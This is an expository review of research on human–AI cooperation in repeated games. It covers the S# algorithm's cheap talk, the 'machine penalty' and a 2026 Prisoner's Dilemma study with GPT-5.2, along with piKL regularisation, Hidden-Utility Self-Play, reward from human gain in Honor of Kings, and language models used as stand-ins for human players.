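The researchers suspected that the players needed cheap talk, the economists' term for non-binding messages that are free to send. People use it to agree on a plan before they act. S# (pronounced "S sharp") is S++ with the ability to send and respond to messages.

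Before a game starts, S# uses the payoff table to work out which compromises the two players could reach. It weights their payoffs r₁ and r₂ by a number ω between 0 and 1 and finds the joint plan that maximises

$$y=\omega r_1+(1-\omega)r_2$$

For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might pay 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. With ω = 0.5, the best plan is mutual cooperation. With ω = 0.9 it is (5, 0), which favours S#, and with ω = 0.1 it is (0, 5), which favours its partner. S# also considers alternating between two plans, such as taking turns to defect, which averages 2.5 each. It keeps five compromises that range from generous to greedy.

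Each compromise gives S# two strategies. One plays its part of the compromise and never punishes. The other makes the same offer but punishes a partner who deviates, until the partner has lost more than it gained by deviating. In the example, a partner who defects once against an offer of mutual cooperation earns 5 instead of 3, then at most 1 a round during punishment. After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as without the defection, so S# punishes for a second round, which leaves the partner with 7 instead of 9. Three other strategies, including one that maximizes its worst-case payoff and a simple learning algorithm, bring the total to thirteen.

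Like S++, S# has a target α for its average payoff per round. It considers only strategies that could reach the target, and after following one for m rounds it updates the target:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}=\lambda^m\alpha+(1-\lambda^m)R$$

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target moves. If λ were 0.9, three rounds of mutual defection would lower a target of 3 to about 2.5. Strategies that involve less than full cooperation would then be considered again.

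At the start of each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's until both have sent theirs. In S#, each strategy has its own rules linking events in the game to messages. A punishing strategy opens by proposing its plan and making a threat. It praises the partner for complying and complains otherwise. If the partner has profited from a deviation, S# announces a punishment, sends gloating messages while it lasts, and then declares forgiveness and proposes the plan again. The messages come from the strategy S# is currently following, so they usually match what it does next.

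S# also uses its partner's messages. When the partner proposes a plan, S# narrows its choice to strategies that fit the plan and still meet its target. Following a partner's plans could make S# easy to exploit, so it gives less weight to messages from partners who don't follow their own proposals. It also stops sending messages to a partner who keeps ignoring its proposals.

In the last of three user studies, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game with each other and with S#. The software hid each partner's identity. A round counted as mutual cooperation if the two players chose the outcome with the highest Nash bargaining product.

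| Pairing | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Infrequent | About double |
| A person and S# | Infrequent | About double |
| Two copies of S# | About the same as pairs with a person reached with messages | Far more consistent than any pair with a person |

People did about as well with S# as with each other, and they rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages. They were also about as likely to think S# was human as to think a real person was. The comparisons involved 66 participants, so they could have missed moderate differences. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

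An early version of S#, which sent messages but ignored its partner's, also did well in a more complicated game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and score points for a valid set. They can split the blocks evenly and get 18 points each, or alternate who gets the best set and average 25 each. People earned substantially more with each other when they could send messages, and so did this version of S# when it played with people.

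Crandall and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation of human pairs to people breaking promises and abandoning cooperation that was working. S# rarely did either. People who abandoned cooperation nearly always lowered their own payoffs. The researchers estimated that if everyone had avoided both habits and otherwise behaved the same, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#.

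The estimate assumes that nothing else would change, but people who could count on their partner might have become more trusting or more tempted to cheat.

### The machine penalty

When people know that their partner is a machine, they often cooperate less. Psychologists call this drop the machine penalty. One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave selfishly and protect themselves. Another is that they expect it to cooperate and take advantage of it.

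Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people to tell these explanations apart (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021). Participants played a game once, so they had no reputation to protect. They knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they predicted what that partner would do. The AI's choices imitated those of people in the same game.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and nothing for the first player. In Stag Hunt, players get 100 points each if both cooperate, while a defector gets a guaranteed 50, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator.

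| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The results suggest that people cooperate less with an AI because they are more willing to exploit it. They expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, and they cooperated less with it only where defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating. In Stag Hunt, where it does not, the difference was not significant, which is evidence against the idea that people defect because they want to beat a machine. The clearest case is the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that her partner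 has cooperated. The difference there was 41 points and is very unlikely to be chance.

The evidence from the other games is weaker. Karpus and colleagues report one-sided p-values of 0.028 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken, but two-sided tests would put both slightly above 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants were a little less likely to expect cooperation from the AI than from a person. If they had expected it equally from both, and had otherwise responded in the same way, they would have cooperated with the AI about 38% of the time. Lower expectations therefore account for roughly 3 points of the 13-point gap.

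In the last experiment, players could repay a partner who had taken a risk for them without benefiting from it. Of the players with a human partner, 43% did so, compared with 22% of those with an AI. Those who exploited a person felt significantly guiltier than those who exploited an AI.

These people may not have done anything wrong. If nobody receives the AI's points, a person who takes 100 instead of 70 earns more and harms no one. In later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game. They cooperated more in Chicken than before, but the researchers attribute this only partly to less exploitation, since participants had also become more cautious in general.

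In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether the penalty persists over at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner can retaliate. They recruited 698 people online and paired about half with another person and the rest with S++, which sends no messages. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misinformed the rest, to separate the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of what people believed the partner to be.

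Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a person. They cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. Another 190 people knew they were playing a bot. Telling them that people do better when they treat it like a human made no noticeable difference.

The penalty wasn't significant in the first round. It appeared in rounds 2 and 3, when participants responded less generously to a supposed bot than to a supposed person who had made the same moves. Later rounds are harder to interpret because the bot was also reacting to the participants. Its target payoff fell over the game, and fell further when people knew it was a bot. S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation when its target is low, so the ten-point gap may reflect both people's reluctance to cooperate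 with a bot and the algorithm's response to that reluctance.

The 2019 result also limits what we can conclude from the success of S#. S# matched human partners in a study that hid its identity, so the study could not measure whether people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine.

### Is the penalty general, or does talking remove it?

Many researchers think that the penalty is general. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2021) cites studies in which people lied and cheated more when they thought they were dealing with a machine, offered machines less when forming teams, and cooperated with them less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a review of 138 papers that found lower cooperation with machines and weaker emotional responses to them, as well as three papers from 2025 in which cooperation fell when people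 knew they faced an AI. One of the three, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, shows that the concern extends to language models as well as older bots like S++.

The opposing view is that the penalty occurs only when people cannot talk to their partner. Much of the evidence comes from such experiments, and talking is one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation between people. The doubling of cooperation with S# fits this view, although participants did not know what S# was. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2025 experiment in which communication increased cooperation with language models in games played once.

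A robot experiment from 2021 complicates both views. According to Karpus and colleagues, people cooperated less with a talking robot that was open about being a machine than with other people, yet the human-robot pairs cooperated more efficiently than human pairs. A pair can therefore do better even when the person is less willing to cooperate.

### Playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran the most direct test of the communication view. They had 234 people play an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in university laboratories between March and June 2026. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven games, with a new partner or a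 freshly reset AI each time, and earned £5 plus £0.08 per point from one game chosen at random.

Cooperation makes sense in this game if the partner is willing. Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Continued cooperation earns an expected 5 × 30 = 150 points. Defecting at once earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the four further rounds expected on average, or 105. In general, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the probability of continuing is at least

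$$\frac{37-30}{37-17}=0.35$$

But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the partner plays either grim trigger or constant defection, cooperating is better when the chance of grim trigger is at least 27%. A conversation can raise a player's estimate of that chance.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and participants knew they were playing a chatbot. One group played it without chat, a second with one chat before each game, and a third with a chat before every round. A fourth group played other people, with a chat before every round.

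| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Laboratory | Birmingham | Lancaster | Lancaster | Birmingham |
| Chat time | – | 180 seconds | 120 seconds a round | 40 seconds a round |
| Participant cooperated | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Both players cooperated | 45.3% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 69.0% |

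One chat before the game raised participants' own cooperation by 35 points, and chatting before every round added less than one more point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chat added little because there were few breakdowns in cooperation to repair. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games in every group, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

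The group without chat shows that people can withhold cooperation even when doing so lowers their own score. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98–100% of these games and then mostly played like tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. Always defecting against such a partner earns 105 points on average, the same as in the grim trigger example, while cooperating earns 150. Yet constant defection best described the play of about 40% of participants. Unlike the second player in the Trust game, they didn't gain by defecting.

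When players could chat every round, both cooperated in 83.2% of rounds if the partner was an AI and 69.0% if it was another person (p < 0.001). Participants' own cooperation rates differed by 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.051), and by only 3.0 points in the last three games (p = 0.56). Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no "machine penalty" once people can talk, meaning that cooperation with an AI is no lower than with a person.

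### Did people follow different strategies?

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. Their method takes a list of candidate strategies and asks how likely each would make a participant's recorded moves, if the participant made a slip with probability γ in any round. For participant i and strategy k, the likelihood is

$$P_i(k)=\prod_{R}(1-\gamma)^{I_{iR}^k}\,\gamma^{\,1-I_{iR}^k}$$

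I is 1 if the move in round R is the one that strategy k prescribes and 0 otherwise. The method then finds the mix of strategies that best explains everyone's moves. These are the estimates for the two groups that chatted before every round:

| Strategy | With the AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40.1% | 14.6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| Grim trigger | 12.4% | 28.3% |
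| Win-stay, lose-shift | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Punish a defection for two rounds | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| Always defect | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Anwar and Georgalos read this as a change in behaviour, in which people reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The data support a weaker claim, because all the strategies in the table except constant defection prescribe cooperation until someone defects. If both players cooperate for five rounds and γ is 0.1, for example, each of these strategies gives the moves the same likelihood, 0.9⁵ or about 0.59. Rounds after a defection, the only ones that can distinguish these strategies, made up 16.1% of rounds with the AI and 28.5% with a person. Anwar and Georgalos also warn that the estimates are least certain where cooperation is highest.

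The AI's steadiness makes the problem worse. A tit-for-tat player is easiest to identify when her partner defects first, and if her partner never defects, she looks exactly like someone who always cooperates. With chat every round, cooperation with the AI broke down in 31.7% of games, and the person defected first in 95% of those, so the AI defected first in at most about 1.6% of games. People could therefore use the same strategy with both kinds of partner and still produce quite different estimates. The difference for "always cooperate" is also not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.062), and more than half of the estimated mix with the AI still consists of strategies that depend on earlier play.

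In the chat before a game, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for how it would play in 98% of its contributions, compared with 21% of participants' contributions. Messages between people had a median length of two words, and only 3% stated a rule. People seem to have used chat to signal that they meant to cooperate, while the AI explained what it would do if they didn't cooperate.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants keep their promises but carry out only about half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the group that chatted with the AI every round, and it combines threats by people and by the AI. Participants made only about 14 of the roughly 558 threats in that group, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108. The finding therefore mostly describes the model, which often did not punish defections after threatening to. Some participants may have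 learned that they could defect without much risk.

### What the lead over human pairs consists of

The 14-point difference in joint cooperation depends on the AI's behavior as well as people's, so it doesn't measure how differently people treat an AI. Joint cooperation between two people fails if either defects, but with an AI that nearly always cooperates, it fails almost only when the person defects.

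As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose that every person cooperates in 83% of rounds, independently of the partner, and that the AI always cooperates. The human-AI pair then cooperates jointly in 83% of rounds and the human pair in

$$0.83\times 0.83\approx 0.69$$

or 69%. These are almost exactly the two figures that Anwar and Georgalos report, although in the illustration people treat both partners identically. The match is partly a coincidence, because real partners respond to each other. Participants with human partners cooperated in 76.3% of rounds, which would give a joint rate of only 58% if their choices were independent, well below the actual 69.0%.

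The published figures allow a better calculation. Both players cooperate whenever the person cooperates, except when the partner defects:

$$P(\text{both cooperate})=P(\text{person cooperates})-P(\text{person cooperates, partner defects})$$

The last term is 84.7 − 83.2 = 1.5 points with the AI and 76.3 − 69.0 = 7.3 points with a person. So about 8.4 points of the 14.2-point lead come from participants cooperating more with the AI, and 5.8 come from the AI less often failing to cooperate when they did. The split is approximate because the researchers average the two measures in slightly different ways.

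Participants' own cooperation also depends partly on the partner, since people are likely to retaliate after a defection. Retaliation within a game can't affect its opening round, because the partner hasn't yet moved. In that round, participants cooperated about 89% of the time with the AI and 83% with a person. This smaller gap may still reflect what participants had learned to expect from each kind of partner in earlier games.

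The same problem affects the joint measure in Crandall and colleagues' study. A human pair has two people who might break an agreement, a person paired with S# has one, and two copies of S# have none. If S# differed from a human partner only in being steadier, people should have done better with it than with each other. They did about equally well, so S# was probably a worse partner in some other way, perhaps while it was still trying out less cooperative strategies.

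### How secure is the comparison?

The statistical tests overstate how certain the lead is because they treat the 54 participants in the human group as independent, although the two members of a pair share every joint result and affect each other's choices. The p-value for joint cooperation, reported as below 0.001, is probably too small, and the p-value for participants' own cooperation may be too.

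Taken at face value, the p-values imply that participants cooperated more with the AI than with other people over all seven games, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 17 points for the difference. For the last three games, the interval runs from about 7 points less cooperation with the AI to about 13 points more. Both intervals exclude a ten-point penalty like the one in 2019, so the experiment is decent evidence against a penalty of that size when people can chat, if the two groups were otherwise comparable.

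The group that played people was in Birmingham, while the group that chatted with the AI was in Lancaster because the researchers had run out of participants in Birmingham. They argue that both laboratories recruit similar students and used the same instructions and software. Still, if Birmingham students were a few points less cooperative, that alone could explain a lead of 3 or even 8 points for the AI group. The group without chat was also in Birmingham, so the measured effect of talking to the AI could include a difference between laboratories, but a 35-point effect is too large to explain that way.

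The researchers also gave people 120 seconds per round to chat with the AI and 40 seconds with another person, to allow for delays in the AI's replies. Some of the extra time was lost to waiting, but participants may still have had more chance to reach an understanding. The AI also spelled out its plans, while a human partner typically typed two words. If longer chats help, the human reference score of 76.3% is too low for a fair comparison.

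An earlier experiment with the same payoffs and the same probability of continuing suggests that human pairs can do better. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied pairs of people, and Anwar and Georgalos calculated the cooperation rates from their data:

| Participants' own cooperation | 2024, human partner | 2026, AI partner | 2026, human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
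| No chat | 26.1% | 48.9% | – |
| One chat per game | 78.8% | 84.1% | – |
| Chat every round | 89.7% | 84.7% | 76.3% |

In the earlier game, the signal that determined payoffs showed the wrong move 10% of the time. This noise makes cooperation riskier, so players need a 40% chance of a cooperative partner to justify cooperating, instead of 27%. Anwar and Georgalos therefore don't compare cooperation levels between the two games. But noise should lower cooperation, and human pairs who chatted every round cooperated 13 points more in 2024 than in 2026. Compared with the 2024 figure, people's cooperation with the AI would be 5 points lower instead of 8 points higher. The human reference score differed more between the two experiments than people's cooperation differed between AI and human partners.

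The gaps in the table matter most for the claim that communication removes the penalty. No group in 2026 played other people without chat, so nobody knows whether these participants would have cooperated less with an AI than with people when they couldn't communicate. The 2024 figures suggest they would not have, since human pairs without chat cooperated in only 26.1% of rounds, but noise may account for much of that low rate. Anwar and Georgalos take participants' frequent defections against a cooperative AI as a sign of the penalty, yet people without chat also defect against each other. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot show whether communication has a different effect with an AI than with a person.

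Settling the question would take an experiment in one laboratory with four groups, in which participants have a human or an AI partner, with or without chat. Both groups that chat should have the same effective time to talk. The main outcome should be the participant's own first move. Falsely labeling some partners, as in the 2019 experiment, would also separate the effect of believing that the partner is an AI from the effect of how the AI writes and plays.

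The AI may have been the better partner for participants even if they treated it no differently from a person. The figures imply that a participant earned about 26.2 points a round with another person and at least 27.6 with the AI, or more if GPT-5.2 did not retaliate when she defected. The normalised scores are 0.71 with a person and at least 0.81 with the AI. As with the rest of the comparison, the laboratory and the chat time may explain some of this advantage.

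## Should an AI aim to play as people do?

Whether an AI should play as people do depends on what it is for. GPT-5.2 cooperated more steadily than people did, which may have made it a better partner. The same steadiness would have been an error if a researcher had wanted the model to stand in for the students.

| Aim | What counts as success | Role of human play |
|---|---|---|
| Predict people | The AI makes the moves that people make | The answer to copy, mistakes included |
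| Be a good partner for people | The person does well: a high J(H,AI), or a high payoff of her own in a mixed-motive game | Information about the partner |
| Reach the best outcome | The result is close to the social optimum | A starting point to improve on |

An AI can aim to predict how a person plays, to be a good partner to her, or to follow the best joint plan, and an agent that succeeds at one of these aims can fail badly at another. Suppose a cook in Overcooked always carries her soup the long way round the counter. A model that predicts her takes the long way too, a good partner stays off that route so that she can pass, and in the best joint plan nobody uses it. The aims overlap, since it is hard to be a good partner without some idea of what the other player will do, and no plan that includes a person can ignore her habits.

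### The piKL rule

Human regularisation lets a researcher adjust, with one number, how much an agent copies people and how much it plays for the score. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version called piKL, which later agents for Hanabi and Diplomacy use.

The rule needs a human model, usually a behavioural clone, which gives the probability h(a) that a person would make move a. It also needs an estimate Q(a) of the game's outcome after that move. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues obtained Q by simulation. On each turn, their agent guesses its hidden cards with a network trained for the purpose, tries a legal move, and simulates the rest of the game with a model of both players. It runs 10,000 of these simulations, divided evenly among the legal moves, and averages the scores for each move.

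The agent then chooses the probabilities P(a) that maximise

$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{h(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected score, and the second is the KL divergence between the agent's choices and the human model's. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one move to another, so Q(a) − λ ln(P(a)/h(a)) must be the same for every move. Solving for P(a) gives the piKL rule:

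$$P(a)\;\propto\;h(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

In Hanabi, λ is measured in points. For every λ points by which one move's expected score exceeds another's, the odds of the agent choosing it over the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.7. When λ is large, the score hardly matters and the agent plays like the human model. When λ is small, the agent nearly always makes the move with the highest expected score.

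For example, suppose people in some position hint 80% of the time and play a card 20% of the time, and the expected final score is 20 after the hint and 21 after the play.

| λ | Probability of the hint | Probability of the play |
|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The two moves are equally likely when λ is 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. Hu and colleagues report that in fully cooperative games, always making the move the rule rates most likely works better than choosing at random according to the rule's probabilities. An agent that always made the most likely move would hint when λ was above 0.72 and play when it was below.

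The more points a mistake loses, the more the rule reduces its probability. Suppose that people have a 5% chance of playing a card that loses the last life, which turns an expected 20 points into 0 under strict scoring. The agent's chance of making this mistake is only 0.7% when λ is 10 and practically zero when λ is 1. A bad habit that loses half a point is much harder to remove. Its odds fall by only 5% when λ is 10 and by 39% when λ is 1.

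If two moves have the same expected score, the agent chooses between them exactly as the human model does. The rule therefore suits games with conventions, where several codes would often work equally well for partners who shared them, and following the human model leads the agent to the code that people use.

piKL's penalty is most severe when the agent makes moves that people avoid. If the human model gives a move zero probability, a piKL agent will never make it, however good it is. The penalty that Dizdarević and colleagues used for their Hanabi proxies runs in the opposite direction and is most severe when the agent abandons moves that people make.

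### Simulated scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained their clone on the games from BoardGameArena and then used piKL to generate 250,000 new games. To represent players of different skill, they drew λ for each player from bell-shaped distributions with means of 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then trained a single network to imitate all these games, with the mean λ as an input, so that one model could play at several levels. Finally, they trained a partner for it by reinforcement learning. These are average scores in simulated games, under strict scoring:

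| Player | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained as its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 19.72 | 23.19 |
| piKL model, mean λ of 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| piKL model, mean λ of 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| piKL model, mean λ of 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

Even heavy regularisation adds about two points to the clone's score. This fits the arithmetic above, since a few serious mistakes cause much of the loss under strict scoring. Reducing λ from 10 to 1 adds less than one more point.

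The clone scores higher than the people it learned from, who averaged 15.88. It always plays the move it predicts to be most likely, so it avoids mistakes that only a few players would make in a given position. This makes it a doubtful model of those players, and the piKL models' scores are even further from the players' average. The piKL models may be better models of strong players, which is what Hu and colleagues wanted, but these scores can't show whether they are.

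The 23.19 in the first row is the score of an ordinary best response to the clone, trained with no penalty. Hu and colleagues suspect that this agent had learned to exploit quirks of the clone, because a partner that weak should not allow such a high score. When the agent does something no person would do, the clone responds more or less arbitrarily, and the agent can learn to exploit that. A real person would be confused, or might give up on the game. The regularised partner, trained with a λ of 0.1, is meant to avoid such moves. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with people, it did only modestly better than the ordinary best response.

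### Does playing like people cost strength?

Up to a point, an agent can become stronger and more human at the same time. Jacob and colleagues tested this in chess and Go, where researchers had already trained clones on large collections of human games. They added a search that looks ahead while staying close to the clone's choices, with a setting that works like λ. They then counted how often the agent's most likely move matched the person's move.

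| Clone of | Clone alone | With search, best setting | With search, least regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but well outside the margin of error of about 0.1 points. Most of the search settings tested predicted people better than the clone alone and also beat it in more than half of their games, and some won over 90%. This is probably because good players think ahead. The clone picks moves without doing so, and search adds back some of that planning. In chess, search helped most in predicting players stronger than the ones the clone had learned from, which supports this explanation.

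With too little regularisation, predictions of people became less accurate than the clone's. The Hanabi agents that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning never predicted people better than the clone, whatever the penalty. So search, at least, can improve play at first without making prediction worse, but after that a researcher has to choose between predicting people and winning.

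### Modelling others with one λ and playing with another

An agent doesn't have to play the way it expects others to play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses one λ, the weight on staying close to human play, to model the other players and another to choose the agent's own moves. If both are high, the agent imitates human play. If only the others' λ is high, the agent plays close to a best response to human play. If both are low, it plays an equilibrium that doesn't depend on human data.

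These settings correspond roughly to the three aims, but the last is only safe when the players share a payoff. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who all use low values will defect, while people often cooperate. An agent that stayed close to human play would therefore come nearer to the social optimum than one that only maximised its payoff.

The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus plans as if everyone's λ came from a distribution of values, then plays with a low λ itself. In no-press Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and have to coordinate through their moves because they can't talk. The tournament involved 62 people, and each game put one agent with six of them, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

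This is good evidence that a model of human play helps an agent succeed among people. An earlier agent called DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played badly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself. Training it from a human starting point helped but did not keep it close to human play, so the penalty needs to stay in place throughout training. However, the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was a good partner. The scores in a drawn game add up to 1, so a higher score for the agent meant a lower total for the six people.

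Hu and colleagues also varied λ by purpose, using values from 1 to 10 to model people and 0.1 to train a partner for those models. When the finished agent plays with real people, it searches with a λ of 2, but stays close to the trained partner instead of the human clone. The search is meant to prevent disastrous moves in positions the agent never met in training, and to change little else.

### When people want something other than the score

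Human play is a questionable target if people are not trying to do what the game rewards. In the piKL rule, the policy h comes from people, but the value Q counts only game points. If a player gives up a point because she enjoys a risky play, the rule treats her choice the same as a mistake, and a lower λ moves the AI's policy further away from it.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen with two recipes, three-onion soup and three-tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns more. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play only ever made onion soup, because every partner in their training pool had learned to do the same. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

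The proposed solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains partners who want other things. It gives each partner a hidden reward:

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

Here φ_k records whether an event such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup has happened, and w_k is a randomly chosen weight that may be positive or negative. The partner maximises its hidden reward, while the agent it trains with maximises the ordinary game score. Many random weights produce nearly the same behaviour, so the method keeps only partners whose event counts differ clearly. The final agent then trains with 36 partners, half from this pool and half trained on the game score. It never sees a partner's hidden reward and has to infer the partner's goal from its moves.

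The method has some theoretical support, since for any fixed way of playing there is a hidden reward that would produce it. However, this applies only to people who don't adapt during the game, and the researchers' choice of which events to count limits what the pool can contain.

With the human proxies from Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, HSP scored higher than three similar methods in one kitchen and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The proxies learned from games with only onion soup, so they were a poor test of the advantage HSP was built for. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the team with HSP averaged 277.9 points, and the teams with the other methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. The script was not in HSP's training pool, but random event weights produce preferences like this one for tomatoes, so the test favoured HSP.

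In one test, 60 volunteers each played in one of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as much as possible. They preferred HSP in the free games. In the scored games, HSP did about as well as the other agents in two simple kitchens and better in a harder one. In a kitchen with many recipes, it averaged 382.5 points, against 323.5 for the next best agent.

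In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, HSP was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone else had started, which it did about 1.4 times a game. It still put wrong ingredients in such pots 0.21 times a game, but the other agents did so 0.37 to 0.41 times. When people chose onions, HSP scored nearly as well as the best agent, with 340 points to 344.

Each group had only about 12 people. None of them played with another person, so the study has no human reference score. It does show that an agent can allow for what people want without copying how they play. Partners who pursue the real score also matter, since the agent did worse in the hardest of the three onion kitchens when the researchers left them out of the pool.

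### Rewarding an agent for what people gain

HSP still trains its final agent to maximise the game score. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, changed the agent's objective instead. They worked with Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, and surveyed 30 experienced players about their main goals. A high personal performance score (the MVP score) got more votes than winning. The other popular goals were taking part in more of the action, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources.

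Adding the person's progress on these goals to the agent's reward also rewards the agent for goals that a good player would achieve whatever the agent did. Gao and colleagues tried this reward in simulation, with a model of human play in place of the person. The agent learned to follow its simulated teammate around for the whole game, and the team won far less often.

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages. In the first, the human model plays alongside the original agents, and a network learns to predict V(s), the progress it will make on its own goals from each situation s. In the second, the agent tries new behaviour, and the algorithm calculates the human gain from action a:

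$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[G^H\mid s,a\right]-V(s)$$

Here G^H is the progress the human model goes on to make. The agent learns to help by comparing each action with the average of those that produce a positive gain. It also keeps its original reward for winning and does half its training in teams without a human model, so that it doesn't forget how to play.

V(s) is a kind of human reference score, but it measures what people achieve with the original agents as teammates, not what they achieve by themselves. The method would therefore show a gain even if the original agents had been hindering people.

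The 30 players then teamed up with four agents of one kind at a time, without knowing which kind, for 20 matches each. The original agents, called Wukong, were trained only to win.

| Players | Teammates | Matches won | MVP score | Highlights | Share of action | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Wukong | 52% | 8.86 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.30 |
| Top 1% | Trained on human gain | 46.7% | 10.28 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 6.28 |
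| Top 30% | Wukong | 34% | 7.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4.98 |
| Top 30% | Trained on human gain | 30% | 9.10 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5.80 |

With the new agents, the weaker players did better on every personal goal than the strongest players did with Wukong. Participants also rated the new agents higher for overall experience.

Both groups won fewer matches. If each player had ten matches with each kind of agent, the overall win rate fell from 43% to 38%, only slightly more than one standard error. But simulations with 10,000 games per agent also showed a small fall, so the drop is probably real. Gao and colleagues suggest letting the agent help with personal goals only when its team is doing well, with a threshold that depends on how much the player cares about winning.

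Wukong may be the better agent if the aim is to win, but these players seem to have preferred the other agents as partners. Here, recorded human play is a level to exceed, so the agent does not need to imitate it. The measured goals are only substitutes for enjoyment, and an agent that sets up highlights for a player might become less satisfying after hundreds of games.

### Language models compared with human records

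Language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so some researchers hope they can replace human participants in experiments. Records of human play are the right standard for this use because the models must predict what people would do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, language models often don't meet this standard because they cooperate more than people do.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 4 while the cooperator got nothing. People cooperated in 56.1% of choices when they kept the same partner, but in 28.5% when partners changed every round and nobody could build trust.

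The models chose between "blue" and "yellow", so that they would be less likely to recognise the game, and their instructions told them to play as a human with limited ability to calculate. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time, with both fixed and changing partners. Google's Gemma cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners, and Falcon was above 87% in both cases. Only Microsoft's Phi was sometimes less cooperative than people, but its cooperation rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones, the opposite of the change seen in people.

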